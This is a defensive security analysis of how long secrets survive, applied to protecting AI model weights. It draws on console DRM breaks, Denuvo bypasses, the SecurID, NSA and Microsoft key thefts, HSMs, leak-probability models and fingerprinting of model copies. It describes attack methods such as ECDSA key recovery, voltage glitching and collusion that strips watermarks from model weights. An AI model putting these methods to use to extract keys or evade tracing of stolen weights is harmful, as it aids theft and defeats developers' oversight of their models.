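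| Console | Launch | Break that undermined its chain of checks | What failed |
|---|---|---|---|
| PlayStation 3 | November 2006 | December 2010, after about 4 years | Sony reused a secret number when signing software |
| Nintendo Switch | March 2017 | April 2018, after about 13 months | The boot ROM contained a programming error |
| Xbox One | November 2013 | March 2026, after more than 12 years | A researcher disrupted the chip's power as it started |

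Sony signed PlayStation 3 software with a standard method called ECDSA. Each signature combines a numerical fingerprint of the program, z, with Sony's private key, d, and a number k that should be random and new every time. The result is a pair of numbers, r and s, that anyone can read. The number r depends only on k, and s satisfies the equation

s × k = z + r × d

(The arithmetic keeps only the remainder after division by a fixed large number.) An outsider knows s, z and r but not k or d. One signature therefore gives one equation with two unknowns, which is not enough to find either. Sony used the same k repeatedly, so a second signature gave another equation with the same two unknowns. Subtracting one equation from the other removes d:

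k = (z₁ − z₂) / (s₁ − s₂)

Putting k back into either equation gives the private key. A group called fail0verflow presented this result at a conference in Berlin in December 2010. Anyone with the key could sign software that the console would accept as Sony's own. Sony changed its system software and banned modified consoles from its online network, but it could not force an update on owners who stayed offline. Sony's mistake was in how it produced signatures on its own premises, since both ECDSA and the part of the console that checked signatures were sound.

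The Switch's protection failed because of an error in the boot ROM of its Nvidia chip. The code did not properly check the length of certain USB messages, so an attacker could run other software before any signature checks. Nintendo could correct the error in new consoles but not in those already sold. In the conference talk *The Power of Physical Access*, Trent (2019) used the Switch to argue that copy protection on games will always fail against people who can handle the machine, even if they have almost no money.

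The Xbox One is the main evidence against that view. Tony Chen of Microsoft said in a 2019 talk, *Guarding Against Physical Attacks*, that hackers had modified every earlier console to play pirated games. By then, the Xbox One had been on sale for nearly six years without that happening.

Microsoft had designed the console on the assumption that the owner was the attacker. According to 3mdeb's *Platform Security Summit 2019 impressions. Part 1* (2019), an account of another talk by Chen, Microsoft trusted only the main processor, whose parts were too small to alter at a reasonable cost. An owner could tamper with or imitate everything else, so the console treated data from the disc, the hard drive and even the working memory as suspect. A separate security processor controlled start-up. Each key was available only at the stage that needed it, and built-in fuses prevented the owner from going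 back to older software with known flaws.

Microsoft's stated aim was to make an attack on the console cost more than ten games, or about $600, so that an owner would save money by buying the games. According to 3mdeb, the designers also assumed that attackers would not spend thousands of dollars on the tools chip manufacturers use for analysis. This approach also depends on each owner having to pay for a separate attack, whereas DVD owners could download DeCSS for free.

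Microsoft could also replace most of the console's software. RE//verse's *Hacking the Xbox One* (2026), a conference abstract, explains that each layer had its own protection and keys that changed between versions, so a break in one version did not work on the next. In 2024, for example, a researcher published a way to take over the operating system that ran the console's apps, and Microsoft blocked it with an update. The boot ROM was the only critical code that Microsoft could not replace, so the company protected it with random delays and repeated checks that made start-up hard to observe and disrupt.

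Markus Gaasedelen broke the Xbox One's boot ROM and presented the work at the RE//verse conference in March 2026. TechSpot called it the first public, reproducible breach of the console's hardware-level defences. Schneier on Security's *Microsoft Xbox One Hacked* (2026) describes how the attack briefly lowered the processor's supply voltage twice during start-up. The first drop made the processor skip the step that set up memory protection, and the second let Gaasedelen make it run code of his choice. He could not see inside the chip, so he had to infer what it was doing from its power use and other outside signals. According to Semiconductor Engineering's *Breaking The “Unhackable” Xbox One*, the effort took roughly a hundred thousand to millions of restarts.

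Microsoft cannot patch the flaw, but the attack works only on the 2013 model and requires several hardware modifications (Pure Xbox, 2026). It may therefore be too much trouble for most people who only want free games, in which case the protection still serves Microsoft's economic aim. That level of deterrence would be of little use to an AI developer, which can lose its weights through a single compromised machine.

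### Denuvo and the first weeks of sales

PC games run on open machines whose owners can inspect and change almost everything. Denuvo, an Austrian product now owned by the security company Irdeto, tries to stop people from altering a game to remove its copy protection. Maruccia, in *Denuvo may have reached the end*, dates it to 2014, when it protected the football game *FIFA 15*. Denuvo adds checks throughout a game's code, and anyone making a traditional crack has to find and patch them, which can take months. The cracker then has to start again on the next game, so for years cracking one game did not open the whole catalogue the way breaking CSS had for DVDs.

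The time to a first crack varied widely. TorrentFreak (2018) reported that crackers were by then opening many Denuvo-protected games within days or weeks, and that the company had begun to present its product as a way to delay cracking just after launch. Other games stayed protected much longer. *Assassin's Creed Shadows*, released in March 2025, was still uncracked when a new method of attack spread about a year later.

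The new method used a hypervisor, a program that runs beneath the operating system. It intercepted Denuvo's checks and returned the answers a legitimate copy would produce, so nobody had to remove the protection from each game. In early 2026 pirates released *Resident Evil Requiem* within hours of its launch. TorrentFreak's *Game Pirates Beat Denuvo with Hypervisor Bypasses* called the speed and scale unprecedented. Maruccia reported that every known Denuvo game on PC soon had a crack or a bypass, except for a small group of virtual-reality titles. This was close to a class break, after more than eleven years of game-by-game attacks on Denuvo.

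People who used the bypasses had to turn off important Windows security features, and a flaw in the hypervisor could expose the whole computer. Many players preferred to wait for traditional cracks, including those by an anonymous programmer called voices38. Irdeto promised stronger versions of Denuvo, and in September 2026 Denuvo sued voices38 in California over 26 games. Van der Sar, in *Denuvo Sues Game Cracker ‘voices38’ for Bypassing its Anti-Tamper DRM*, believed this was Denuvo's first lawsuit against a cracker in a US court.

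The lawsuit had mixed results. DenuvOwO, a group that had released dozens of bypasses, disbanded and reportedly cited the case, according to VGC's *Denuvo asks to subpoena Discord, Valve and Reddit to identify hacker*. But Van der Sar's *Denuvo Fails to Unmask Game Cracker ‘voices38’, Eyes Private Tracker and Crypto* reported that requests to Discord, Valve and Reddit failed to reveal who voices38 was. In November voices38 cracked *Phantom Blade Zero* less than a month after its release. The game had already sold more than four million copies across all platforms, according to eTeknix's *Phantom Blade Zero’s Denuvo Protection Has Been Cracked*.

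The value of a few weeks' delay depends on how quickly games earn their money. KitGuru's *Study shows Denuvo is only effective up to 12 weeks after release* reports that William Volckmann, a researcher at the University of North Carolina, studied 86 Denuvo games released on the online shop Steam between September 2014 and the end of 2022. Some lost their protection almost immediately and others kept it for months. He used this variation to estimate what each game would have earned if nobody had cracked it.

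The method works only if the timing of a crack is close to random. If crackers targeted the most popular games first, for example, games cracked early would differ from the rest in ways that also affected sales. Volckmann found that neither price nor user ratings explained the timing, according to heise online's *Copy protection for games does not have to last long*. This supports the method, though crackers could still have responded to something the study did not measure.

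WN Hub's *Cracking Denuvo protection in the release week results in a 20% drop* (2024) reports that a game lost about 20 per cent of its total revenue if Denuvo was cracked in the first week, about 5 per cent if it was cracked after six weeks, and almost nothing after twelve. These figures roughly fit a loss that halves every three weeks. Denuvo protected an estimated mean of 15 per cent of revenue and a median of 20 per cent, according to the abstract quoted in The FPS Review's *Piracy Causes a 20% Drop in Game Revenue, Denuvo DRM Research Finds*.

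Volckmann concluded that publishers could remove Denuvo after twelve weeks at little cost, and might even gain some customers who dislike the software. The estimates are harder to apply to 2026 because they come from years when pirates mostly used ordinary cracks. A bypass that requires people to weaken their computer's security may reduce sales less, even if it appears on the day a game is released.

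### What lasted, and how weights differ

The Xbox One's protection lasted longest, at twelve years, and its designers had gone furthest in treating the owner as an attacker. The hardware was probably only part of the reason, because hackers also had less to gain than on earlier consoles. Microsoft let owners switch the machine into a developer mode that ran their own programs, which removed one common reason for breaking in. Many of its games also came out on PC, where they were easier to pirate. One console is not enough evidence to separate the effect of better engineering from that of weaker motives.

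Sellers protected their products better by keeping an essential part on their own computers than by hiding it on the customer's. According to *Copyright and DRM*, software companies learned from decades of cracked programs that hobbyists would eventually remove any check that ran entirely on a PC. Many companies moved important functions to their own servers and sold subscriptions, which largely stopped customers from copying the software. Closed AI models already work this way. Denuvo and the consoles are therefore better evidence of what would happen if a developer put protected weights on customers' hardware than of how secure its own data centres are.

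A publisher can tolerate losing a game's protection after twelve weeks because most of the sales are over by then. A stolen model can remain useful to the thief for much longer, even if rivals catch up within months, so twelve weeks would seldom be enough for model weights.

The attackers were also different. The person known as bunnie, who took apart the original Xbox, was a graduate student at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology and told Darknet Diaries that he had dismantled every console he owned since childhood. Others were hobbyists, independent researchers or small pirate businesses, and rarely states. Even Cary's $105,000 would be trivial for an intelligence agency, and a state could easily buy the chip-analysis tools that Microsoft assumed its attackers would not. The Xbox One's twelve years show how long good hardware can resist people of modest means, but a state might have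 needed far less time to break it.

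## Secrets that organisations kept on their own systems

Closed weights are more like a secret on a company's own computers than a film on a disc, because an attacker has to break in or get help from an insider. The owner can also limit access, watch who uses the secret and change the defences at any time. Secrets like this should last longer than DVD keys, and some have. But thieves have taken such secrets from a security company, an intelligence agency, one of the world's largest software companies and a wartime weapons laboratory.

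### SecurID: one theft behind 40 million tokens

The US security company RSA sold SecurID tokens, small devices that display a new login code at short intervals. The token calculates each code from a secret number called a seed, and the computer checking the login uses a copy of the seed to calculate the expected code. Every token has a different seed, which nobody can change, according to Channel Insider's *RSA to Reissue SecurID Tokens*.

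Separate seeds avoid the weakness of HDCP, where the keys from about forty devices were enough to work out all the others. They don't help if someone steals the manufacturer's records of them, as probably happened at RSA. On 17 March 2011, RSA disclosed that intruders had extracted information about SecurID, but said it was confident that the information did not enable a successful direct attack on customers. In June the company confirmed that attackers had used it in an attempt to break into Lockheed Martin, a US defence contractor. Finextra's *RSA offers to replace all SecurID tokens following corporate hack attacks* (2011) reported that RSA was offering to replace virtually all of the 40 million tokens in use. RSA still had not said exactly what it had lost, but many security experts believed it was the seeds.

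RSA noticed the attack while it was under way but still lost the data. Noticing an attack that early was unusual. In *Written Testimony* to the US Congress, RSA's executive chairman, Coviello (2011), cited a study by the telecoms company Verizon in which 86 per cent of breached organisations learned of the breach from someone else, such as the police or a customer.

### The NSA's hacking tools

From the summer of 2016 into 2017, a group calling itself the Shadow Brokers published hacking tools that belonged to the US National Security Agency (NSA). One of them, EternalBlue, exploited a flaw in Windows that Microsoft did not know about. The NSA had used the tool for more than five years, and some officials had discussed whether the flaw was too dangerous to keep from Microsoft, according to Daily Herald's *NSA never intended for its hacking tool to get out*.

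The NSA warned Microsoft after learning of the theft, and Microsoft issued a patch in March 2017. Many computers still lacked the patch that May, when the WannaCry attack used the flaw to hit more than 300,000 machines, according to International Business Times' *WannaCry Ransomware Attack*.

The tools may have been exposed long before anyone published them. Reuters' *Probe of Leaked U.S. NSA Hacking Tools Examines Operative's 'Mistake'* (2016) reported that investigators were focusing on the theory that an NSA operative had carelessly left some of them on a remote computer. According to the digital rights group EFF (2016), which cited the same unnamed officials as Reuters, the mistake had happened about three years earlier and the NSA had learned of it soon afterwards. The agency then watched for signs that other countries were using the tools and apparently found none.

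Symantec's *Buckeye* found that a hacking group of that name had used versions of some NSA tools at least a year before the Shadow Brokers leak. Axios' *China-linked group used NSA hacking tools before they leaked* (2019) connects the group to China. Its versions differed from the ones the Shadow Brokers published, so they may have come from another source. Buckeye could have rebuilt the tools after observing an NSA attack, since every use of a hacking tool gives the target a chance to record it.

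### The Microsoft key that nobody saw leave

When someone signs in to a Microsoft service, the company's servers issue a digital pass signed with a secret key. Email and other services accept a pass if the signature is valid, so anyone with the key can make passes for other people's accounts.

In May 2023 a hacking group known as Storm-0558 began breaking into email accounts with a key that Microsoft had created in 2016. According to the US Cyber Safety Review Board's *Review of the Summer 2023 Microsoft Exchange Online Intrusion* (2024), the group has ties to China and got into the mailboxes of 22 organisations and more than 500 people, including the US commerce secretary. It downloaded about 60,000 emails from the State Department alone. The key was meant for consumer accounts, but a flaw in Microsoft's software let it open business and government accounts too.

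Microsoft had planned to retire the key in March 2021, but it replaced these keys by hand and stopped doing so that year after the process was linked to a major outage. The State Department, not Microsoft, discovered the intrusion in June 2023, when an alert written by its own staff and nicknamed "Big Yellow Taxi" went off. The alert relied on logs that Microsoft supplied only with a more expensive licence. Microsoft had cancelled the key by the end of the month.

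Microsoft then investigated 46 possible explanations for the theft, including an insider and a quantum computer. In September 2023 it announced that the key had probably leaked in a crash dump, a file that a computer saves when a program fails, but it never found a dump containing the key. When the Cyber Safety Review Board finished its review in March 2024, Microsoft still did not know how or when Storm-0558 had obtained the key. The key may therefore have stayed secret for almost seven years or for much less. Microsoft suspects that the theft was connected to a 2021 intrusion, in which the same group got in through the account of an engineer whose company Microsoft had bought. If so, the theft went unnoticed for about two years.

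### Atomic bomb designs

The Manhattan Project, the US programme that built the first atomic bombs, employed more than 100,000 people during the Second World War, most of whom did not know what they were making. It concentrated bomb design at Los Alamos, an isolated laboratory in New Mexico that opened in 1943, and the army censored the staff's letters.

The Soviet Union got the design of the atomic bomb from people the Manhattan Project had trusted with it. Theodore Hall, a 19-year-old physicist, began passing information to Soviet contacts in late 1944. Klaus Fuchs, a German-born physicist on the British team, handed over a detailed description of the plutonium bomb in June 1945, a month before its first test. Neither had to get past access controls, because their work gave them access to the design. AI companies have the same problem with insiders. A Google engineer, for example, copied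 confidential files about the company's AI systems.

US codebreakers identified Fuchs in 1949 from Soviet messages intercepted during the war, and he confessed in January 1950. They also identified Hall, but he was never charged, and the public learned about him only in the 1990s.

Even with Fuchs's description of the American bomb, the Soviet Union still had to produce plutonium, and it did not test a close copy until August 1949, four years later. It would probably have built a bomb without the spies, but it would have taken longer. Someone who stole model weights would have far less left to do, because they could rent the chips needed to run the model.

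| What was taken | People with access | How long it stayed secret | How the loss came to light |
|---|---|---|---|
| SecurID data, probably token seeds | No public figure | Unclear, and different for each token | RSA noticed the attack in progress |
| NSA hacking tools | No public figure | More than five years of use for EternalBlue, possibly less for others | The Shadow Brokers published them, though the NSA may have known of an earlier exposure |
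| Microsoft signing key | No public figure | Seven years at most | A customer noticed strange access to its email |
| Plutonium bomb design | Part of the Los Alamos staff | Under two years from the laboratory's opening | Codebreakers read Soviet messages years later |

### A key that never leaves its box

Nobody is publicly known to have stolen the key that protects the internet's root name servers. These servers are the starting point for turning a name such as example.org into a computer's numeric address. ICANN, the non-profit that coordinates internet names, uses the root key to sign a list of other keys, which sign the root's records. These signatures let computers that look up addresses reject forged records. A thief with the root key could make forgeries that pass this check.

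The DNS root zone has had signed records since 2010. ICANN first changed the root's key-signing key in October 2018 and scheduled the second change for 11 October 2026, according to slides on nog.fi, a Finnish network operators' site. Each key has therefore had to stay secret for about eight years. *Root KSK Rollover 2026* (Arends, 2026) describes the second change as planned and routine, so it is not a response to a theft.

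ICANN keeps the key in hardware security modules (HSMs), devices that use a key without releasing it. An HSM generates the key internally. To get a signature, a computer sends the HSM a numerical fingerprint of the data, and the HSM sends back only the signature. Many HSMs erase their keys if someone tries to open the device.

The root key uses a method called RSA, after the inventors who also founded the company. It has a private number, d, and two public numbers, n and e. To sign a fingerprint h, the HSM multiplies h by itself until it has h^d, divides by n and returns the remainder. With toy values of n = 33, e = 3 and d = 7, a fingerprint of 4 gives:

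4^7 = 16,384, which leaves a remainder of 16 when divided by 33

The signature is 16. Anyone can check it with the public numbers:

16^3 = 4,096, which leaves a remainder of 4 when divided by 33

This matches the fingerprint, so the signature is valid. The real n has more than 600 digits, which is meant to make it infeasible to work out d from the public numbers.

An intruder who takes over a computer connected to an HSM can request signatures until the owner cuts off their access, but cannot take the key and use it elsewhere. The root key is harder still to misuse, because ICANN normally uses it only about four times a year, at in-person ceremonies that require several people. These precautions can also make the key harder to replace. Verisign, which helps ICANN run the root, reports in *2024-2026 Root Zone KSK Rollover* that the COVID-19 pandemic disrupted the ceremonies and delayed the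 key change. ICANN later had to abandon a replacement key generated in 2023 because its HSMs were reaching the end of their life.

### Why the same box cannot hold a large model

The root key is 2,048 bits long, or 256 bytes. A one-terabyte model is about four billion times larger.

The chips running a model also read its weights constantly. In the simplest design, they read every weight each time they produce a token, which is a word or part of one. One read can serve many customers at once. At 20 tokens a second for each customer, the chips running one copy of a one-terabyte model read 20 terabytes a second, or about 1.7 million terabytes a day. Many recent models use only some of their weights for each token, but different tokens use different weights, so all the weights must stay in memory. A popular service runs many copies of the model across thousands of chips.

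A developer can protect the stored weights by encrypting them and keeping the decryption key in a hardware security module (HSM). But the chips that run the model can't calculate with encrypted weights, so they need a decrypted copy, which an attacker can try to steal instead.

Even small keys can be difficult to keep in an HSM if many computers need them. Microsoft explains that networked HSMs are hard to scale and each request takes time, so some programs ask the HSM to release the key if the rules allow it. Virtualization Review (2024) notes that HSMs were not built for distributed systems like Microsoft's sign-in service. The Cyber Safety Review Board accepted that traditional HSMs may not be viable at some scales, and recommended isolating keys and releasing them as little as possible.

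After the Storm-0558 attack, Microsoft moved its signing keys into HSMs and began replacing them automatically. Microsoft's *Securing our future* (2025) reports that it then moved the signing service for consumer accounts to confidential virtual machines, a form of confidential computing. Microsoft says that by November 2025 it had also moved about 95 per cent of the machines that sign passes for business accounts. AI developers hope to protect weights similarly, by making the AI chip itself the guarded device. Such a chip is much more complicated than an HSM, which leaves more room for mistakes.

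The size of the weights does make one HSM-like defence more effective. Rodriguez and Harris (2024), in *Sella Nevo on who's trying to steal frontier AI models*, interviewed one of the leaders of RAND's study of weight security. Nevo said that hundreds of people had access to the weights even at the most careful AI companies, and suggested giving many of them a restricted connection instead. Researchers could run any code they liked on a secure server, but the server would send back no more than, say, 100 bits a second. At that rate a signing key would leak in about 20 seconds. A one-terabyte model would take:

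8,000,000,000,000 bits ÷ 100 bits per second = 80,000,000,000 seconds, or about 2,500 years

A thousand such connections together would still take two and a half years. The limit works only if there is no faster way to get the weights out. A company could not apply it to its public service, which has to send far more text to customers.

### What famous thefts can and cannot show

These four thefts are well known because they caused great damage or embarrassment, so they can't be used to estimate how often secrets are stolen. Suppose organisations kept 200 secrets of similar value for ten years each, and thieves took four. The rate would be 4 thefts in 2,000 secret-years, or 0.2 per cent a year. If there were only 20 such secrets, it would be 2 per cent. If only one theft in five became public, the rates would be 1 and 10 per cent respectively. Nobody knows which figure is closest, because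 organisations rarely announce that they have kept a secret and often don't notice thefts.

Some apparent successes also turn out to be failures, because the secret had reached a government with a strong interest in it. Bletchley Park, the British codebreaking centre, is a famous example of a large group keeping a secret. About 9,000 people worked there, and its breaking of German ciphers stayed hidden from Germany, and from the public until the 1970s. But John Cairncross, who worked there, passed decrypted messages to the Soviet Union during the war.

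Stolen weights would probably be harder to detect than stolen keys. Storm-0558 had to use its stolen key on Microsoft's servers, which left traces that the State Department found. The SecurID data was useful only for logging in to another organisation's network. A thief can run a stolen model without the developer's servers, so using it leaves no such traces.

The cases may also be connected. According to the Cyber Safety Review Board, security researchers link Storm-0558 to the SecurID theft and to a 2009 campaign against Google and more than twenty other companies. Google rebuilt its sign-in system after that attack. Among other changes, it began recording many of the passes it issued, so that it could reject forgeries even if they carried a valid signature. The Board criticised Microsoft for not making comparable improvements. AI developers should likewise expect capable attackers to keep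 trying for years, even after repeated failures.

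## How the chance of a leak grows with holders and time

We can't tell from the famous thefts how often organisations lose their secrets, but the number of holders matters at almost any rate of loss. A holder is an organisation, or a site under separate management, that has a copy of the weights. A leak from any one holder is enough to lose the weights, whereas breaking HDCP took about forty keys.

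### The simplest model

Suppose that each of N holders has the same chance, p, of losing a copy in a given year, whether through theft, carelessness or betrayal. Suppose also that p never changes and that the holders are independent, so trouble at one has no bearing on the others. A holder gets through one year without a leak with probability 1 − p. The weights stay private for t years only if all N holders manage this every year, which takes Nt successes in a row. The chance of at least one leak is therefore

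1 − (1 − p)^(Nt)

Nobody has measured p for AI developers. With an illustrative value of 1 per cent, the chance of a leak within two years is

3 holders: 1 − 0.99^6 ≈ 6 per cent

100 holders: 1 − 0.99^200 ≈ 87 per cent

The half-life is the time at which the chance of a leak reaches 50 per cent. Setting (1 − p)^(Nt) equal to one half and taking logarithms gives

t = ln 2 / (−N ln(1 − p)) ≈ 0.69 / (Np)

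The half-life is about 23 years for three holders and eight months for 100. Even with three holders, the chance of a leak in the first ten years is 26 per cent.

The risk depends only on the product of N and t, so 100 holders have the same risk over two years as three holders over 67 years. Better security can offset extra holders only if it reduces each holder's risk in proportion. For 100 holders to have the same combined risk as the three, each would need a yearly risk of about 0.03 per cent.

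### A leak rate from three scandals

In a widely reported paper, *On the Viability of Conspiratorial Beliefs*, Grimes (2016) used data from three real scandals to try to estimate a leak rate. He wanted to know how long a large group could hide something like a faked Moon landing. He considered only deliberate or accidental leaks by insiders, not discovery by outsiders.

| Secret | People counted | Years until exposure | Estimated leaks per million people per year |
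|---|---|---|---|
| PRISM, an internet surveillance programme run by the NSA | 30,000 | 6 | 4.09 |
| The Tuskegee study, in which US health officials left Black men with syphilis untreated | 6,700 | 25 | 4.20 |
| Unsound forensic work at the FBI | 500 | 6 | 245 |

To get these rates, Grimes assumed that each secret had at least a 50 per cent chance of coming out by the time it did. He then used the lowest rate, to favour the conspirators. At that rate, about 2,500 people could keep a secret for five years, or 1,250 for ten, with a 5 per cent chance of exposure. At the FBI rate, the five-year limit would be about 40 people.

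The range is just as wide for an AI company. If 300 employees can access the weights, the chance of a leak from inside is about 0.12 per cent a year at the lowest rate and 7 per cent at the highest. The illustrative 1 per cent falls within this range, but so would many other guesses. The range doesn't include the risk from outside attackers.

Some weaknesses in the data make the estimates too high and others make them too low. Grimes used only secrets that had come out. Hagen (2022) objects in *Do Conspiracies Tend to Fail* that nobody knows how many have stayed hidden, so the true leak rate could be lower. Grimes accepted that this was possible but thought his generous assumptions elsewhere more than made up for it.

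The headcounts are probably too high, which makes the rates too low. The figure for PRISM is the NSA's entire staff, but *The maths of the paper disproving conspiracy theories don't add up* (Robbins, 2017) suggests that only hundreds or even tens of people may have been involved. If 300 people knew, the rate would be a hundred times higher. The Tuskegee study is an odd case because its researchers published their results in medical journals.

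Hagen also reports the philosopher M Dentith's objection that none of the three whistleblowers was a conspirator, because they had come across other people's wrongdoing. Hagen replies that they at least worked inside the institutions concerned, but agrees that an institution's size is a poor guide to how many people could have found out. An AI developer could avoid this problem by counting the accounts that can access its weights.

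Grimes's formula also gives odd results for very large groups. It uses the chance of at least one leak in a year, 1 − (1 − p)^N, as the average number of leaks per year, so that average can never exceed one. As a result, no group, however large, can reach a 95 per cent chance of exposure in less than three years. For the 411,000 people who worked for NASA at its peak, Grimes gets 3.7 years, while the simpler formula gives 1.8. The two formulas give almost identical results when leaks are rare.

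A more serious error affected groups whose size changes. Grimes's curves showed the total chance of exposure falling as conspirators died, which is impossible, because a secret that has come out cannot become secret again. The commenter nmrqip (2016), in *Basic mathematical flaw in the methods section*, pointed this out on the journal's website three days after publication. Grimes (2016), in *Correction*, replaced the formula with

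L = 1 − exp(−∫₀ᵗ φ(s) ds)

Here L is the chance of exposure by time t and φ(s) is the leak rate at time s, so the cumulative risk never falls. The change did not affect his conclusions, which concerned groups of constant size. He used the corrected form again in *Medical disinformation and the unviable nature of COVID-19 conspiracy theories*.

The corrected version applies to weights because developers add and remove holders. In the simple model, it means adding up the holders in each year. With 50 holders in the first year, ten in the second and three in the third, the total is 63 holder-years. If each holder-year carries a 1 per cent chance of a leak, the overall chance is 47 per cent. Repeating Grimes's mistake, by using the final three holders for all three years, would give only 9 per cent. Taking copies back reduces later risk but does not undo an earlier leak.

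### Whether secrets are becoming harder to keep

The formula also assumes that p stays constant, which is doubtful over 23 years. *The Declining Half-Life of Secrets* (Swire, 2015) argued that secrets that would once have lasted 25 or 50 years were becoming more likely to leak. Swire, a professor at Georgia Tech, had served on a group that reviewed US surveillance for the Obama administration. His preview of the paper, on the website Just Security, gives three causes.

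The first is that computers make leaks easier to publish. Daniel Ellsberg struggled to get the Pentagon Papers, a secret history of the Vietnam War, published in 1971, whereas WikiLeaks can post files without a newspaper's help. The second is that intelligence agencies now depend on contractors and technologists who may not share the agencies' attitude to secrecy. Nobody Swire spoke to in the intelligence community called Edward Snowden, who exposed PRISM, a whistleblower. A leader at a large Silicon Valley company told him that more than 90 per cent of its employees would call Snowden one.

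Swire's third cause is a change in how agencies spy. They now break into phones and software that ordinary people also use, which gives insiders a stronger reason to speak out and leaves more traces than listening from a distance. They also deal with many young companies that have no experience keeping government secrets.

Swire uses "half-life" loosely and supports his claim with examples rather than measurements of how long secrets last. His first two causes plausibly apply to weights, since a leaker can post a file anywhere and AI companies hire from the same pool of technologists. The third applies mostly to espionage.

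A rising p matters most when there are few holders, because the weights are then likely to stay private long enough for p to increase substantially. If p starts at 1 per cent and doubles every five years, the half-life for three holders falls from 23 years to about ten. For 100 holders it remains about eight months.

### When holders differ or share a weakness

In practice, some holders are less secure than others. Suppose nine of ten holders each have a 0.1 per cent risk of a leak per year, and the last has a 10 per cent risk. The chance of at least one leak within a year is about 11 per cent, nearly all of it from the last holder. Eliminating the risk from the other nine would lower the total only to 10 per cent, while reducing the last holder's risk to 1 per cent would lower it to about 2 per cent. A developer that shares its weights therefore gains most by improving security at its least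 secure holder or removing that holder.

Holders are not fully independent either. They may use the same chips, cloud software or security contractor, and one flaw in a shared product could expose them all. If q is the yearly chance of a leak through such a shared supplier, the formula becomes

1 − (1 − q)^t (1 − p)^(Nt)

If the supplier's shared product has a 2 per cent chance of causing a leak each year (q), and each holder adds a separate 1 per cent chance (p), the chance of a leak over two years is about 10 per cent with three holders and 6 per cent with one. Reducing the number of holders (N) cannot bring the chance below about 4 per cent, because even a single holder depends on the supplier. To go lower, the developer has to make the shared product safer or stop relying on it.

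The basic formula can also overstate the danger of having many holders if they share a weakness. Suppose each of 100 holders has a yearly risk of 1 per cent, all of it from the same supplier. Either all of them leak or none do, so the chance of a leak over two years is 2 per cent instead of the 87 per cent the formula gives. The true chance is probably somewhere in between, since holders share some equipment but have their own staff.

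### When attackers choose their targets

The formula treats leaks as random accidents, but a thief looks for the easiest way in. A thief who can find one weak holder doesn't need to attack the others. If one organisation in twenty has a serious weakness, the chance that at least one holder has it is 14 per cent with three holders and more than 99 per cent with 100.

On the other hand, extra holders add little risk if they are all equally secure and the thief can make only one attempt, because the chance of success is the same whichever holder the thief chooses. A state that can attack many holders, or keep trying after a failure, benefits much more from extra holders.

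Concentrating secrets in fewer places makes each place a more attractive target. The US Office of Personnel Management, for example, held personnel records on 22 million government employees and family members, and lost them in a breach that Just Security cites as evidence of how exposed secrets have become. A developer that cuts its holders from 100 to three should expect attackers to put more effort into each of the three.

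That extra attention would cancel the benefit of cutting 100 holders to three only if it raised each remaining holder's yearly risk from 1 per cent to about 28 per cent, which would bring the two-year risk back to 87 per cent. The case for small cuts is much weaker. Going from five holders to three brings no benefit if the yearly risk at each rises from 1 per cent to 1.7 per cent. A developer might do better to keep all five and spend the money on security.

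### Marking copies to identify a leaker

If a developer has to give copies to many holders, it can try to deter leaks by putting a forensic watermark in each copy, a hidden mark that identifies the recipient. If a copy turns up in public, the developer can read the mark to find out whose it was. This is a form of traitor tracing, which *Tracing Traitors* (Chor, Fiat and Naor, 1994) introduced for cases where many parties have access to sensitive data. In pay television, for instance, each subscriber's decoder can have its own set of keys, so the keys in a pirate decoder identify the subscriber whose decoder was copied.

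The main difficulty with marking copies is that holders can compare them and find the places where they differ. Boneh and Shaw address this in *Collusion secure fingerprinting for digital data*.

| Holder | Mark |
|---|---|
| A | 1 1 0 0 |
| B | 1 0 1 0 |
| C | 1 1 1 0 |

A and B can see that their copies differ in the second and third positions. If they set both to 1, the leaked copy has C's mark, and the developer accuses an innocent holder. They cannot find the first and fourth positions, because their copies agree there. Good tracing schemes therefore rely on marks that several holders share.

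Holders of a model can try to remove the marks without finding them, by averaging the weights of their copies. Fei, Dai and colleagues (2026), in *Efficient, Robust, and Anti-Collusion Fingerprinting of Image Diffusion Models*, showed that this could defeat existing marks on image generators while the merged model still produced good pictures. *Averaging Collusion Breaks Traceability in Personalized Neural Audio Watermarking* (2026) describes a similar attack on marked audio, in which the average of several copies can carry the mark of someone who took no part.

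Fei and colleagues' defence makes averaged copies useless. They reorder and rescale some of the numbers in each copy and flip the signs of others, so that the changes cancel out within that copy but not between copies. When they averaged two copies of the image generator Stable Diffusion v2, a standard measure of error in the pictures rose from 23 to 79. Colluders can still leak one copy unaltered, but its mark identifies its holder.

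Other researchers try to trace the mixture. *ZK-Trace* (2026) tested marks on small classification models, with ten holders in each trial. The method identified the source of all 160 single copies and traced 712 of 720 two-copy averages without accusing an innocent holder. It did worse against larger groups.

Nasery, Hayase and colleagues (2025), in *Scalable Fingerprinting of Large Language Models*, use marks that the owner can check without seeing the weights. They train each copy to give unusual answers to secret questions, then ask a suspicious service those questions. They fitted 24,576 such questions into Llama-3.1-8B, a small open-weight model, with little loss of performance. When they inserted 8,192, more than 60 per cent survived further training.

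Three colluding holders could run their copies side by side and refuse any question on which the answers differ. To counter this, Nasery and colleagues assign each question at random to about 24 per cent of the copies. With 2,048 questions, the number that any three copies share is about

2,048 × 0.243³ ≈ 29

The colluders cannot detect these 29, since all three copies give the same answer. An innocent holder's copy would contain only about seven of them, so the colluders stand out. In tests with 2,048 marked copies and groups of three, the method almost always found at least one colluder when there were more than about 2,000 questions.

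Larger groups are harder to trace. For a group of K colluders among N copies, with an allowed failure rate of δ, Nasery and colleagues prove that a number of questions proportional to

2^K × K^(K+1) × log(N/δ)

is enough to catch at least one. Going from three colluders to five multiplies this by about 770, while adding more honest holders hardly changes it. They expect groups to stay small because running K models costs K times as much. That is a reasonable assumption about a business selling a cheap copy, but less so about a government.

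Marks can also stop working once people learn how they are checked. Nasery and colleagues assume that a secret question may be useless after one test, because the suspect can then block it. *Copyright and DRM* adds that it is still hard to design marks that survive once attackers know how the detector works.

### When marks do not deter

A rational holder will not leak if the penalty multiplied by the chance of getting caught exceeds the gain, so even imperfect marks can deter leaks. *BlackCATT* (2026), which studies models that several parties train together, notes that colluders have no reliable way to estimate their chance of detection. A cautious company with a contract to lose might not take the risk. However, a participant could leak an earlier version of the model, which would be somewhat worse but carry weaker marks.

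A foreign state has much less to fear, because it is largely beyond the reach of courts and contracts. If it runs the model only on its own computers, the developer cannot test the model with secret questions and may never learn of the theft.

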